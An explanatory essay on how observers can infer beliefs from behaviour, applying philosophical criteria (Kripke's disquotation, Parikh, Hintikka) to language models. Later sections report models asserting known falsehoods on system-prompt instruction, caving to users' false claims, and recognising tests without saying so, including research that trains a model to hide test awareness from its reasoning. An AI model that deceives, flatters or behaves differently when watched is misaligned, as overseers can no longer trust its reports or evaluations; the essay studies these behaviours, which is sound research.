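# How to tell from behaviour what a person or machine believes

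## What a criterion of belief is, and the five in use

Belief is the attitude of regarding something as true. A person can believe that God exists or that the mug is on the desk, and philosophers use the word without implying either faith or doubt. People often explain each other's behaviour by their beliefs. In an example from the encyclopedia article *Belief* (Mandelbaum and Ballarini, 2025), Sydney walks to the fridge because she wants a beer and thinks there is one in it. People talk about animals, chess programs and chatbots in much the same way. But nobody can observe a belief directly, so we need a rule for when to say that a person or a machine believes something.

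A criterion of belief is a rule for when an observer may assert that A believes φ, where A is the person or machine and φ, the Greek letter phi, is the content of the belief. To assert this is to ascribe a belief to A. Five criteria are in use, and they can lead to different conclusions about the same system. Explaining why requires a few concepts.

### Belief and its neighbours

Philosophers call belief a propositional attitude. A proposition is what a sentence expresses, so "snow is white" and the German "Schnee ist weiss" express the same proposition. One person can hope that a bridge is closed while another fears it and a third believes it, and all three have different attitudes to the same proposition. Someone who does not believe that the bridge is closed may believe that it is open, may have suspended judgement, or may never have thought about the bridge. It is easy to mistake a missing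 belief for a belief in the opposite, especially with machines.

Knowledge, unlike belief, requires truth. If the city reopened the bridge last week, a driver may still believe that it is closed, but she cannot know it. Davis notes in *Logical Formalizations of Commonsense Reasoning* (2017) that a body of knowledge can never contradict itself, since all of it is true, whereas a body of beliefs might. The traditional analysis defines knowledge as justified true belief. Edmund Gettier attacked that analysis in 1963, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy most philosophers still treat knowledge as a kind of belief. A criterion of belief therefore should not depend on whether φ is true, because it has to pick out false beliefs as readily as true ones.

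Supposing something is also different from believing it. A planner that reasons "suppose the bridge is open; then the van is back by four" does not thereby believe that the bridge is open. In *On the Consistency of Commonsense Reasoning* (1986), the computer scientist Donald Perlis treats a belief as a step at which the reasoning could also stop. He therefore excludes hypotheses that the reasoner later discharges, a logician's term for dropping an assumption after using it in a proof.

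A person can have a sentence in mind without believing it. Perlis remarks that "2+2=5" is surely in his head as he writes it down, though he does not believe it. Similarly, a web archive contains the sentence "the Earth is flat" many times, but nobody concludes that the archive believes it. A criterion of belief therefore needs a further condition to separate beliefs from everything else in a head or a computer's memory. An older version of the Stanford entry, *Belief*, requires that the representation be ready to come up in relevant inferences and in deliberation about how to get what one wants.

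Acceptance is closer to belief and harder to distinguish from it. In an example from the philosopher Michael Bratman, someone about to climb a ladder believes that it is stable but, because a fall would be serious, doesn't take this for granted until she has checked. She believes it without accepting it. A scientist who builds on a theory without thinking it literally true accepts it without believing it. Both cases make it harder to infer beliefs directly from actions.

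### Standing beliefs and degrees of belief

Eve believes that birds are cute. While she watches a sparrow take a dust bath and is thinking this, her belief is occurrent. For the rest of the day it is a standing belief, one she has without thinking about it. Standing beliefs resemble abilities in this respect, since "Corina runs a six-minute mile" can be true while Corina is asleep. Nearly all the beliefs that observers care about are standing ones, but observers see only particular remarks and actions. To apply any criterion that works from behaviour, they therefore have to infer standing beliefs from these episodes.

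So far we have treated belief as all-or-nothing, so that A either believes φ or does not. Many formal theories instead use a degree of belief, a number between 0 (certain that φ is false) and 1 (certain that φ is true). The usual way to determine this number is by a bet. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if the restaurant is open and nothing if it is closed. If a diner thinks the restaurant is three times as likely to be open as closed, her degree of belief p that it is open satisfies p/(1 − p) = 3, so p = 0.75. She should therefore pay up to 75 cents for the ticket.

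Lotteries make it difficult to define all-or-nothing belief as a degree of belief above some threshold. The holder of one ticket in a large fair lottery may put the probability of losing at 0.9999 and still regard the matter as open, while believing outright, with less confidence, that her son is at school. Degrees of belief also don't remove the need for a criterion. *The Many Uses of 'Belief' in AI* (Hadley, 1989) argues that a system that gives φ a probability of 15% must at some point simply hold that φ is 15% likely. If it only gives that estimate a probability too, the same problem arises for the new probability, and the regress has to stop somewhere. We still need to explain what it is for a system to hold the estimate, which is the original question about belief applied to a different proposition.

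### Entailment and consistency

A set of sentences entails another sentence when no possible situation makes all the sentences in the set true and the other false. "The bridge is closed on Sundays" and "today is Sunday" together entail "the bridge is closed today". A set of sentences is consistent when at least one possible situation makes them all true. "The bridge is closed today", "the van crosses the bridge today" and "nothing crosses a closed bridge" form an inconsistent set, although any two of the three could be true together. A set of sentences entails φ exactly when adding "not φ" to it produces an inconsistent set, so entailment and consistency can each be defined in terms of the other.

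Inconsistency in real belief sets is often like that in the example of the three sentences, in that no single belief looks wrong and no two contradict each other.

### Language models

Many of the systems for which this now matters are language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model is a neural network, a very large set of simple units joined by connections whose adjustable strengths are called weights. Training sets the weights, mostly by making the network predict the next piece of text over enormous quantities of writing, and they no longer change in ordinary use. The user supplies a prompt, which is the text the model responds to. As the prompt passes through the network, each unit takes on a value, called its activation. The network uses these activations to compute the next piece of text, adds it to the end of the text so far, and starts again.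 Many current models write out their reasoning at length before they answer, and that reasoning becomes part of the text they continue from. Some also act by running programs or sending messages.

An old-fashioned planning program keeps the sentences it holds true in a file, which its maker can open and read. A language model has no such list. Whatever corresponds to a standing belief would presumably have to be spread over the billions of numbers that make up its weights, and whatever corresponds to an occurrent belief would have to lie in the activations of the moment. Some philosophers have suggested that networks of this general kind represent the world without using anything like sentences. Observers who want to know what such a system believes usually begin with its behaviour, because nothing else about it is easier to interpret.

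### The five criteria

In one sentence each, they are these.

- Assertion: A believes φ if A states φ without prompting.
- Assent: A believes φ if A answers yes when someone asks whether φ.
- Entailment: A believes φ if φ follows logically from other things that A believes.
- Explanation: A believes φ if the best explanation of A's behaviour as a whole includes A's believing φ.
- Action: A believes φ if A relies on φ when it acts.

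John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, used something like the explanation criterion to argue for ascribing beliefs to machines. Perlis's notion of a "use-belief" is a version of the action criterion.

Each criterion uses "if" rather than "only if", so it gives a sufficient condition for ascribing a belief and leaves the case open where the condition fails. "Only if" would make the criteria far more demanding. The assertion criterion, for example, would then imply that a person who never mentions φ doesn't believe it, which is absurd, because people never mention most of what they believe. The entailment criterion can only add to beliefs already ascribed, so it needs another criterion to supply the premises.

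Researchers in artificial intelligence noticed early that they used the word "belief" in different ways. Hadley counted six uses in 1989. A belief could be a sentence in a special region of memory, the proposition that the sentence expresses, or the information it carries, however phrased. It could also be anything derivable from the stored sentences by a logic simple enough to compute with, anything the system could discover within a set time, or a degree of confidence. Most of these uses concern what a system stores and what follows from it, so they fall under the entailment criterion or near it. But Hadley thought the definition based on a special region was circular, because it didn't explain what makes one part of memory the "belief base" and another part not. Hadley proposed that the belief base is the part whose sentences the system takes as grounds for action, or at least as premises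 in reasoning that leads to action. If that is right, storing a sentence is not enough for believing it, and even the definition based on a region of memory depends on what the system does.

### What belief is, or a sign of it

Hadley's second complaint was that researchers would reject a rival's definition because it clashed with ordinary ideas of belief, but when someone found the same fault in their own, they would reply that they had only wanted a practical tool. This points to an ambiguity in all five criteria, since each can be read as an account of what belief is or as a guide to the evidence for it. The difference is like that between a body temperature above 38 degrees, which is roughly what a fever is, and a flushed face, which is a sign of one.

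Philosophers have argued about this longest in the case of action. Dispositionalists hold that to believe φ is to be disposed, across the board, to act as though φ were true. In Robert Stalnaker's version, quoted in *AI Wellbeing* (2025), a person believes φ if they tend to act in ways that would get them what they want if φ and their other beliefs were true. On this view a belief is rather like a personality trait such as extraversion, which need not come from any single internal state. Representationalists reply that believing φ requires an internal representation of φ that plays the right role, and that behaviour is only an outward sign of it.

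The older Stanford entry has a good test case, an alien named Rudolfo who steps out of a spacecraft and becomes a tax lawyer, a football fan and a Democratic Party activist. Nobody knows what is inside his head. A dispositionalist considers it already settled that he believes a field goal is worth three points. A representationalist thinks he very likely believes it, but would want to look inside his head.

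A criterion of belief can be taken as a definition of belief or as a guide to evidence for it, and the choice decides what counts as an objection. Consider a Muscovite who believes in 1937 that Stalin's purges are wrong and tells no one. If belief is defined as what people say, he doesn't hold this belief, unless the definition also covers what he would say if the political climate changed. If speech is only evidence of belief, an observer simply lacks that evidence about him. A similar problem arises with actions, since a person who believes that it is raining takes an umbrella only if she also believes that umbrellas keep off water and wants to stay dry. This is close to fatal for a purely behavioural definition of belief, because the definition has to mention other beliefs and desires, which it was meant to explain. An observer gathering evidence can deal with the problem by finding out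 what else the person thinks and wants.

The same ambiguity affects current disputes about language models, so two people who disagree about whether a chatbot believes anything may agree about what it does. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) reports that early models were not usefully described as having beliefs, but that highly capable ones behave coherently enough for the description to predict their outputs well. It grants that a sceptic could accept all these results and still deny that they are evidence of belief. A representationalist can take that position, but it is much harder for a dispositionalist to defend, because dispositionalists define belief as a sufficiently broad pattern of coherent behaviour. *AI Wellbeing* considers a range of theories of both kinds and concludes that almost all of them allow language agents, systems in which a language model does the planning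 and acting, to have beliefs.

### The delivery planner

This report uses one example from here on. A company has a planner, a program that plans routes for its delivery vans. The planner's memory contains the sentences "the bridge is closed on Sundays" and "today is Sunday". Its goal is to get the parcels delivered by the quickest route a van can drive. A longer road avoids the bridge. The planner does not mention the bridge unprompted. When the dispatcher asks whether the bridge is open or closed today, the planner answers "closed", but then plans a route across it.

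| Criterion | What the observer has to go on | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Assertion | No unprompted statement about the bridge | None either way |
| Assent | The answer "closed" | It believes the bridge is closed |
| Entailment | Two stored sentences, from which "the bridge is closed today" follows | It believes the bridge is closed |
| Explanation | Everything the planner does, taken together | Undecided between a false belief and a stored fact that it did not use |
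| Action | The route across the bridge | It believes the bridge is open |

The table poses a serious problem for anyone who treats the criteria as definitions of belief, because assent and action cannot both define it unless the planner believes both that the bridge is closed and that it is open. If the criteria are treated as evidence instead, the table is a set of mixed evidence, and the task is to decide how much weight to give each item.

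Some of the items are weaker evidence than they seem. The entailment verdict assumes that the two stored sentences are beliefs, but they failed Hadley's own test on this occasion, because the system didn't use them as premises when it worked out what to do. The action verdict depends on the planner's goal. If the company had told the planner to send a van to inspect the barriers, a route to the bridge would have been consistent with the belief that the bridge is closed. The action verdict is also stronger than it needs to be. A route-finder that treats every road on its map as passable never checks whether this bridge is open, so it might be safer to say that it lacks the belief that the bridge is closed than that it believes the bridge is open.

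The two remaining explanations predict different things. If the planner holds a false belief, reminding it of the closure should not change the route, and its answer "closed" needs a separate explanation, perhaps that the planner only looked it up. If the planner didn't use the stored fact, asking it about the bridge just before it plans the route might be enough to make it send the van the long way round. People behave like this too. A driver can tell her family at breakfast that the bridge is closed on Sundays, set off an hour later by the usual road, and say "oh, of course" when she reaches the barrier. Most of us would say she believed it all along but forgot to use it.

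## Belief as what a system says: unprompted assertion and assent

The driver said at breakfast, without being asked, that the bridge is closed on Sundays. That remark is the best evidence that she believed it all along, and it meets the assertion criterion. If she had instead said yes when her son asked whether the bridge was closed, she would have met the assent criterion. Both criteria take a system's own words as the guide to its beliefs. Under the assertion criterion the speaker picks the subject, whereas the assent criterion lets an observer ask about something the speaker hasn't mentioned.

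### Unprompted assertion

People voice very few of their beliefs. Most adults believe that their kitchen is smaller than Portugal, and hardly any of them has ever said so. Speakers usually tell listeners something new, so beliefs that everyone shares, including some of the firmest, are the least likely to come up.

How much A's silence counts against A's believing φ depends on how likely A would have been to speak if A believed it. Suppose an observer starts at fifty-fifty on whether A believes φ, and A would mention φ in 2% of conversations if A believed it and in none otherwise. One conversation without a mention moves the odds of belief from 1:1 to 0.98:1, a probability of about 49.5%. But if A is a passenger in a van heading for the closed bridge, and would speak up perhaps 95% of the time if A believed the bridge was closed, silence moves the odds to 0.05:1, a probability just under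 5%. Silence is strong evidence only when the observer has good reason to think that a believer would have spoken. The Muscovite of 1937 had many opportunities to speak, but his silence is weak evidence because he had good reason to keep quiet whatever he believed.

Speech can mislead too, and not only when people lie. An actor who cries out on stage that the king is dead doesn't believe it. A historian of astronomy who is describing Ptolemy's view may write that the sun circles the earth a page after she last mentioned him. Someone who tells a stranger "I think it's the first street on the left" says "I think" because she isn't sure, and an observer who ignores those words will ascribe a firmer belief than she has.

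Language models routinely make assertions that don't reflect their beliefs. Every output of a language model follows some prompt, so "unprompted" has to mean that the prompt didn't raise φ. Even then, a model asked for a flat-earther's speech will fill it with confident statements. Companies that build products on a model can also give it standing instructions, called a system prompt, which the user normally doesn't see. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 was more likely than recent Claude models to follow system prompts that asked it to assert things it knew to be false, provided it judged that this would do little harm. Someone who saw only the assertions would ascribe the wrong beliefs. To call them insincere, a tester needs other evidence of what the model believes. The honesty test MASK gets this evidence from the model's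 answers when it isn't under pressure to lie.

### The disquotation principle

An observer can also ask a question instead of waiting for the subject to come up. The philosopher Saul Kripke gave the usual statement of what follows from the answer in *A Puzzle about Belief* (1979). If a normal English speaker sincerely assents to "p" on reflection, where "p" is any English sentence, then that speaker believes that p. For example, if Jones assents to "London is pretty", then Jones believes that London is pretty. Kripke called this the disquotational principle because the sentence appears in quotation marks when the speaker assents to it, but without them when the observer reports the belief.

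Each qualification excludes cases where assent may not express belief. A normal speaker uses all the words in the sentence in the standard way and combines them by the usual grammar, which rules out a child who thinks that "pretty" means "large". "On reflection" rules out answers given through inattention or momentary confusion about what the words mean. "Sincerely" rules out lying, acting and irony. The sentence must also be free of ambiguity and of words such as "you", whose reference depends on who is speaking to whom. A man who assents to "You are wonderful" need not believe that the reader is wonderful. Kripke half expected some philosopher to find a qualification he had missed, but he thought the principle, taken in its obvious sense, was self-evident. He added that a similar principle holds for sincere assertion.

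This principle doesn't cover people who don't assent, so Kripke also stated a stronger, two-way form, on which a normal speaker who is not reticent is disposed to assent to "p", sincerely and on reflection, if and only if the speaker believes that p. "Not reticent" excludes people who keep a belief to themselves out of shyness, secrecy or politeness. For everyone else, the two-way form treats failure to assent as showing lack of belief. The one-way form can sometimes show lack of belief too. If a speaker never believes both a sentence and its denial, her assent to "the bridge is not open" shows that she doesn't believe it is open.

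### Pierre

Kripke spelled this out to show that it leads to problems. His argument also assumes that a true sentence stays true when translated correctly into another language. Observers rely on this assumption whenever they report in English what a speaker of another language believes.

Pierre grows up in France speaking only French. From what he has heard of a famous distant city called Londres, he says "Londres est jolie". We can conclude, by disquotation in French and translation into English, that he believes London is pretty. Later he moves to an ugly part of London, where he picks up English from his neighbours without translating and learns that the city is called "London". He assents to "London is not pretty", so we can conclude, by disquotation in English, that he believes London is not pretty. He still stands by "Londres est jolie" because he assumes that Londres is a different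 city.

Kripke considered four things an observer might say about Pierre's present beliefs, and found all of them unacceptable.

Disregarding what Pierre says in French doesn't solve the problem. He certainly believed that London was pretty before he learned English, since he was then just like millions of his countrymen. If his French no longer counts, he must have given that belief up, yet he still repeats everything he ever said in French and insists that he has changed his mind about nothing. Deciding in retrospect that he never had the belief doesn't help either. Marie speaks only French and says the same sentence today, and nobody could then tell whether she believes that London is pretty without knowing whether she will one day learn English and move there.

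An observer who disregarded Pierre's English instead would overlook his belief that London is not pretty. His neighbours plainly believe this, and he is just like them apart from his French past. If an electric shock wiped out his French and everything he learned in France, he would be exactly like them and would have their belief. A shock that only destroys memories can't give anyone a new belief, so he must have had this one before the shock.

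Disregarding both languages combines these difficulties. The remaining option is to accept what Pierre says in both, so that he believes both that London is pretty and that it is not. But Pierre may be a leading logician who would never let a contradiction pass, and he can't find this one by logic because he doesn't know that "Londres" and "London" name the same city. Kripke also gave a variant in which Pierre said in France only that if New York is pretty, Londres is too. Together with "London is not pretty", this entails that New York is not pretty. Pierre can't draw that conclusion without committing a fallacy, since for all he knows the premises concern two cities.

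Under the two-way form, the contradiction is in the observer's beliefs instead of Pierre's. Pierre has no disposition to assent to "London is pretty", so the observer must conclude that he doesn't believe London is pretty. But from what Pierre assents to in French, the observer must also conclude that he does believe it.

The puzzle can arise without translation. In Kripke's other example, Peter hears of a pianist called Paderewski and later of a Polish statesman called Paderewski. He doesn't realise they are the same man, and he doubts that politicians have musical talent. He assents to "Paderewski had musical talent" when thinking of the pianist, and to its denial when thinking of the statesman.

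Kripke offered no solution. He agreed that an observer can describe the situation completely by saying that Pierre thinks the city he calls "Londres" is pretty and the city he calls "London" is not. But he denied that this answers whether Pierre believes that London is pretty. An online bibliography at the Logic Museum lists more than thirty later works on the problem, with no agreement even on which assumption to blame. David Sosa argued in 1996 that similar puzzles arise without disquotation, and Joseph Moore argued in 1999 that people sometimes apply disquotation where they shouldn't.

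Pierre's case is less of a problem for an observer who treats assent as evidence. Pierre might book a holiday in Londres while trying to get out of London, and anyone who knows which name he has in mind can predict both. The problem arises when the observer leaves out the name and reports only the proposition. The delivery planner could be in Pierre's position. Suppose its memory lists the closed bridge as "Mill Bridge" while its map calls the same bridge "crossing 14", and nothing connects the two entries. It would then answer "closed" to a question about Mill Bridge and send the van over crossing 14, with no false entry in its memory and no mistake in logic.

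### Assent as one choice among others

The logician Parikh (2007), in *Sentences, Propositions and Logical Omniscience, or What does Deduction tell us?*, built his account so that assent attaches to sentences from the start. He took over from the theory of betting the idea that people reveal their beliefs by the choices they make. Someone leaving the house chooses between taking an umbrella and leaving it behind. Someone who hears the question "Do you think it is raining?" also faces a choice, this time between Yes, No and Not sure. Parikh's definitions are these:

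- An agent endorses the sentence φ if and only if the agent chooses Yes when asked "Do you think φ?"
- An agent denies φ if and only if the agent chooses No.
- An agent who chooses Not sure neither endorses nor denies φ.

The third option lets the speaker signal a lack of belief, for which Kripke had suggested a separate sign in a parenthetical remark. If the only answers are Yes and No, an observer can't distinguish a person who thinks the bridge is open from one who has no idea.

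The definitions allow an agent to endorse both φ and its denial, though Parikh thought few people would. An agent can also endorse "Hesperus is bright this evening" and deny "Phosphorus is bright this evening", although both names refer to the planet Venus. Parikh therefore concluded that a state of belief can't be just a set of propositions, and he used endorsement to define belief states that are logically incomplete or incoherent. Pierre's case isn't a paradox on this theory, because he endorses one sentence and denies another, and no one has to say which proposition he believes. This is close to the redescription that Kripke rejected as an evasion. It's reasonable if the aim is to record what people will agree to, but it doesn't answer Kripke's question.

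Parikh expected saying Yes and taking an umbrella to go together in people who dislike getting wet, but only as a rule of thumb. If a woman who wants to stay dry says that it is raining and leaves her umbrella at home, she may be irrational, deceiving someone, or unfamiliar with the language. Parikh would judge which by the weight of the evidence. Kripke's terms "sincerely" and "normal speaker" exclude deception and unfamiliarity with the language, so an observer sometimes has to look at actions to find out whether Kripke's conditions hold.

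### Four problems for assent

A question can create the belief it asks about. In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates questions a slave boy who has never studied geometry. The boy knows that a square with sides of two feet has an area of four. When Socrates asks for the side of a square with twice that area, the boy confidently says four feet, which gives sixteen, and then three, which gives nine. Socrates then suggests building the new square on the diagonal of the old one and asks whether its area is double, and the boy answers, "Certainly, Socrates." Socrates argues that the boy had these notions all along. Parikh noted a tension in this argument, since if it were right the boy would not have needed the lesson.

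Defenders of assent can reply that an answer shows only what someone believes when they give it. The boy's yes shows what he believes at the end of the conversation, and his answer of four feet shows what he believed at the start. This reply saves the one-way principle, but the two-way form is harder to defend because it counts people as believing whatever they are disposed to assent to on reflection. Even before the lesson, the boy was disposed to assent after a long enough talk with Socrates. If that much thinking counts as reflection, he believed the right answer all along, and anyone who would accept a proof if taken through it already believes its conclusion. Defenders therefore have to limit reflection to clearing up slips and muddles, as Kripke did. In practice, the speed of an answer is some help. A driver who says at once that the bridge is closed on Sundays is probably reporting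 something she already believed, unlike one who has to work it out from the timetable.

Answers also depend on the wording of the question. Parikh took two examples from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's 2002 Nobel lecture. In the first, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. When asked the price of the ball, 47 of 93 Princeton students and 164 of 293 University of Michigan students gave the wrong answer. The ball costs five cents, though ten is the tempting answer. In the second, people read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who worries about social justice, and 89% rated her more likely to be a bank teller active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. This can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Most of the same people would presumably agree with that if asked, so an observer could reach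 either verdict about their beliefs by choosing the question.

The natural defence is that people gave these answers without reflection. Kahneman said of the bat and the ball that the students had answered without checking. Someone who checks, sees that ten cents makes a total of $1.20 and still says ten cents would be a much stranger case. This defence doesn't work for Hesperus and Phosphorus, or for Pierre, because no amount of checking will tell a person that two names belong to one thing. In those cases, an observer can only ask the question in several ways and report an outright belief where the answers agree.

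Kripke's principle covers only sincere answers, but a sincere answer is one that the speaker believes, so an observer seems to need to know the belief before using the principle to find it. The principle would therefore be circular as a definition of belief. Defenders can reply that it is a rule of inference, and that observers can look for signs of sincerity without already knowing what the speaker believes. Observers can ask what she would gain by lying, whether she says the same to her friends, and whether she acts on what she says. None of these signs is conclusive, and all are weaker for a language model, whose training may have rewarded it for pleasing the person who asks.

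Creatures without language can't assent to anything, which is a problem for defining belief by assent, because it is hard to deny that a thirsty dog running towards a mirage believes there is water ahead. A vervet monkey's alarm call for leopards comes close to an unprompted assertion, but as Parikh pointed out, nothing in the monkeys' behaviour suggests that they could say what a place would be like without leopards. Defenders reply that the principle applies only to speakers. The one-way form gives only a sufficient condition for belief, so it doesn't rule out beliefs in dogs, and the two-way form is explicitly limited to normal speakers of a language. Parikh accepted this limit and distinguished linguistic beliefs, which only adults and older children have, from non-linguistic ones, which they share with animals and infants.

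### Whether a model's answers survive challenge

Language models can answer questions, so an observer can apply the assent criterion to them repeatedly. Doing so shows that their answers depend on more than the question. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) cite earlier work in which models answered simple factual questions fairly consistently when researchers reworded or translated them, but were less consistent on controversial topics. They then put simple factual answers to a harsher test by arguing with the models.

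The study tested core beliefs, which people usually keep even when they can't answer an argument against them, because so many other beliefs depend on them. The researchers chose five false statements: the Earth is flat, the Apollo landing was fake, Barcelona is the capital of Spain, evolution is false, and 2 + 2 = 5. They tested eight models available in October 2025 and eight successors available in February 2026, with five fresh conversations for each model and statement, 400 in all. After the model first rejected the statement, the researchers worked through a script of up to twenty challenges, none of which offered any evidence about Spain, the Moon or arithmetic. Some challenges told the model that it was only repeating its training data and couldn't check it. Others asked it to trust the user as a friend, used its earlier concessions against it, or described its debating habits to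 it. A model counted as giving way if it endorsed the false statement or openly suspended judgement, but not if it only admitted to being less than certain or played along in an explicitly hypothetical way.

Every model gave way on some path. Those in the October group typically did so within three to eight turns, often after calling the same claim "absolutely incorrect", and appeals to friendship and trust worked on all eight. Some of the February models resisted these appeals and explained what was wrong with them, but gave way later, either to sceptical arguments about whether a system trained on text can know anything or to the researchers' repeated comments on how the models were arguing. GPT-4o, one of the October models, agreed that the Earth is flat and then described a sun that moves overhead like a lamp across a ceiling.

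Taken at face value, the assent criterion implies that such a model believed the Earth was round at the first turn, flat a few turns later, and round again at the start of the next conversation. The weights don't change between conversations, so whatever corresponds to a standing belief about the Earth's shape stayed the same, and only the text the model was continuing changed. Sokol and colleagues draw a narrower conclusion, that none of the five propositions had the protected status of a core belief under these conditions. The models defended a proposition while they had a rebuttal and gave it up when they ran out of rebuttals, as people do with claims they regard as open to debate.

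Even this may be too strong. The researchers counted a model as giving way at a given point if it did so in at least one of the five conversations, so their chart doesn't distinguish a model that gave way once from one that always did. They also counted suspended judgement together with reversal. A student who can't answer Descartes may say in a seminar that she no longer knows whether she has hands, but still pick up her bag when she leaves. Sokol and colleagues didn't try their script on people. They also couldn't rule out that a model was pretending without saying so, a possibility Kripke excludes with the word "sincerely". GPT-4o's lamp-like sun is as consistent with make-believe as with a changed belief. The experiment does show that a single yes from a model, late in an argument, is poor evidence of what the model will say on another occasion.

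### Being in a test, and saying so

Testers have measured both unprompted assertion and answers to questions in the same models for one proposition: that the present conversation is a test. Developers test a new model in staged situations before releasing it, and a model that recognises the staging may behave better than it otherwise would, so testers look for signs of recognition. They usually have a second model read the first model's written reasoning and flag any remark about a possible test. Apollo Research (2025), an organisation that tests models for deception, was using this method early in 2025.

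The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tried both approaches on Claude Opus 4.6 shortly before its release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model gives the Institute's results, with two earlier models for comparison.

| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions unprompted that it is in a test | 11.4% | 11.0% | 2.3% |
| When asked, recognises a single conversation as a test | 15% | 12.5% | 45.5% |
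| When asked, picks the test out of two conversations (chance is 50%) | 62% | 72% | 80% |

Of the three models, Opus 4.6 is the least likely to say unprompted that it is being tested, but its answers to questions show the most awareness of testing. Opus 4.5 says it is being tested at about the same rate whether or not it is asked, while Opus 4.6 says so about twenty times as often when asked. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 is good at telling tests from real use but "not consistently forthright about this awareness".

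Some of the jump from 12.5% to 45.5% may have come from Opus 4.6 being quicker to call a conversation a test when someone raises the possibility. A model that called every conversation a test would score 100% on that measure, and the published summary doesn't include how often each model mistook a real conversation for a test. Having the models choose between two conversations avoids this problem, because a general readiness to say "test" doesn't help there. Opus 4.6 is probably also better at recognising tests, but it beats Opus 4.5 by only eight points on that second measure.

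The slave boy's problem also arises here. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* that asking a model in a separate exchange whether a conversation was a test doesn't show that it recognised the test while it was answering. The question itself may have made it look for signs. So the 45.5% can't be read as the share of tests in which Opus 4.6 silently knew it was being tested. The 2.3% can't be read that way either, because unprompted remarks fall whether the model recognises fewer tests or has stopped mentioning them.

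A model could stop mentioning its suspicions that it is being tested for several reasons, including concealment. A commentary on the Opus 4.6 results, *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2*, predicts that later Opus models will recognise tests more often but mention it less, partly for strategic reasons and partly because it will be too obvious to need saying. So far the rate hasn't fallen steadily from release to release. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5, from a different line of its models, voiced such suspicions significantly more often than earlier models. Training also affects the rate. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that models voiced more awareness of tests as reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things out and is rewarded for success, went on. The increase appeared even when the training was aimed only at making the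 model more capable.

Testers can also miss remarks because they can't see them. *Propensity Inference* (2026) counted unprompted remarks only for models whose reasoning its authors could consistently read, since for many others they had only a summary or nothing at all. Those other models may have stated φ plainly in reasoning the observer couldn't see.

To separate what a model recognises from what it says, Donnelly and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B on invented documents about a family of models that put the sign § in an answer whenever they believe they are being tested. They then trained it to leave both tests and the sign out of its written reasoning. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, the original model remarked in 34.5% of cases that it was looking at a test question. The retrained model did so in 17%, but when a system prompt told it that it belonged to the invented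 family, it put the sign in 99.7% of its answers. If the sign works as intended, the original model probably didn't remark on most of the exam questions it could recognise. The sign is an imperfect measure, however, because on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, the retrained model produced it in only 5% of cases, while the original model voiced a suspicion that it was being tested in 14%.

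## Belief as what follows from other beliefs

Once an observer has used another criterion to identify some of a system's beliefs, they can apply the entailment criterion without asking the system anything. For example, if the delivery planner believes the two stored sentences about Sunday, it also believes that the bridge is closed today, even if it has never put them together. People often ascribe beliefs to each other this way. A man who hears that his new neighbour grew up in Lyon assumes that she believes she grew up in France.

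It is hard to decide which consequences of a person's beliefs to count as her beliefs too. She has never thought of most of them, and some would take a mathematician years to find.

### Possible worlds and logical omniscience

The philosopher Jaakko Hintikka gave the criterion its standard exact form in *Knowledge and Belief* (1962). A possible world is a complete way that things could be, so every sentence is either true or false in it. A person's beliefs rule out some worlds and are compatible with others. On Hintikka's definition, A believes φ if and only if φ is true in every world compatible with what A believes. If the dispatcher believes that it is Sunday but has no idea about the weather, then it is Sunday in every world compatible with her beliefs, but wet in some and dry in others. She therefore believes neither that it is wet nor that it is dry.

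This definition has a consequence that takes only a few lines to derive. Klassen, McIlraith and Levesque (2015), in *Towards Tractable Inference for Resource-Bounded Agents*, give the argument in essentially this form:

1. A believes each of the sentences γ₁ to γₙ, so each of them is true in every world compatible with A's beliefs.
2. Together they entail φ, so no world makes all of them true and φ false.
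3. Hence φ is true in every world compatible with A's beliefs.
4. Hence, by the definition, A believes φ.

Logicians call this property logical omniscience. The argument holds however long a proof of φ would be, and whether or not anyone has found one. It also holds with no premises, so A believes every sentence that is true in all worlds.

By Hintikka's definition, anyone who believes the axioms of arithmetic also believes every theorem that follows from them, because there is no world in which the axioms are true and a theorem is false. Giuseppe Peano published a short set of axioms for the whole numbers in 1889. A patient schoolchild can see that they are true; one says that zero comes after no other number. With the usual rules for adding and multiplying, they entail that 2⁶⁷ − 1 equals 193,707,721 times 761,838,257,287. Frank Nelson Cole announced those factors in 1903, but the definition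 implies that everyone who believed the axioms already believed his equation. Parikh reasonably calls this absurd.

Critics noticed the problem early. Klassen and colleagues cite a mostly favourable 1964 review in which Hector-Neri Castañeda complained that Hintikka's versions of knowledge and belief were "much too strong", and a 1972 paper that called real people "logically obtuse".

### What the definition might describe instead

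Hintikka had himself mentioned a way to avoid the problem of logical omniscience, though he didn't favour it. The definition can be read as describing what follows from A's knowledge or beliefs, whether or not A has drawn those consequences. Logical omniscience is then harmless, since it means only that whatever follows from A's beliefs follows from them. But an observer who wants to predict what the planner will do needs to know which consequences it has drawn, and the definition no longer helps with that when read this way.

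Others defend the definition as an idealisation. Physicists ignore friction when they calculate how a block slides down a slope, and perhaps logicians can ignore the limits of human reasoning in the same way. Robert Stalnaker, who himself explains belief in terms of possible worlds, examined this defence in 1991 by asking what the idealisation leaves out. Ignoring friction is reasonable when friction only slightly changes the block's motion, but reasoning is not a small disturbance of this kind. In a passage that Klassen and colleagues quote, Stalnaker objected that any computation is "unintelligible as an activity of a deductively omniscient agent". Someone who already believes every consequence of her beliefs has no use for a calculator, a proof or time to think, and a theory that ignores these things leaves out much of what we wanted it to explain.

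An idealisation can also be a standard that people ought to meet. This is more plausible for consistency than for omniscience. We can fault someone for believing both that the bridge is open and that it is closed, but nobody was at fault in 1902 for not knowing Cole's factors.

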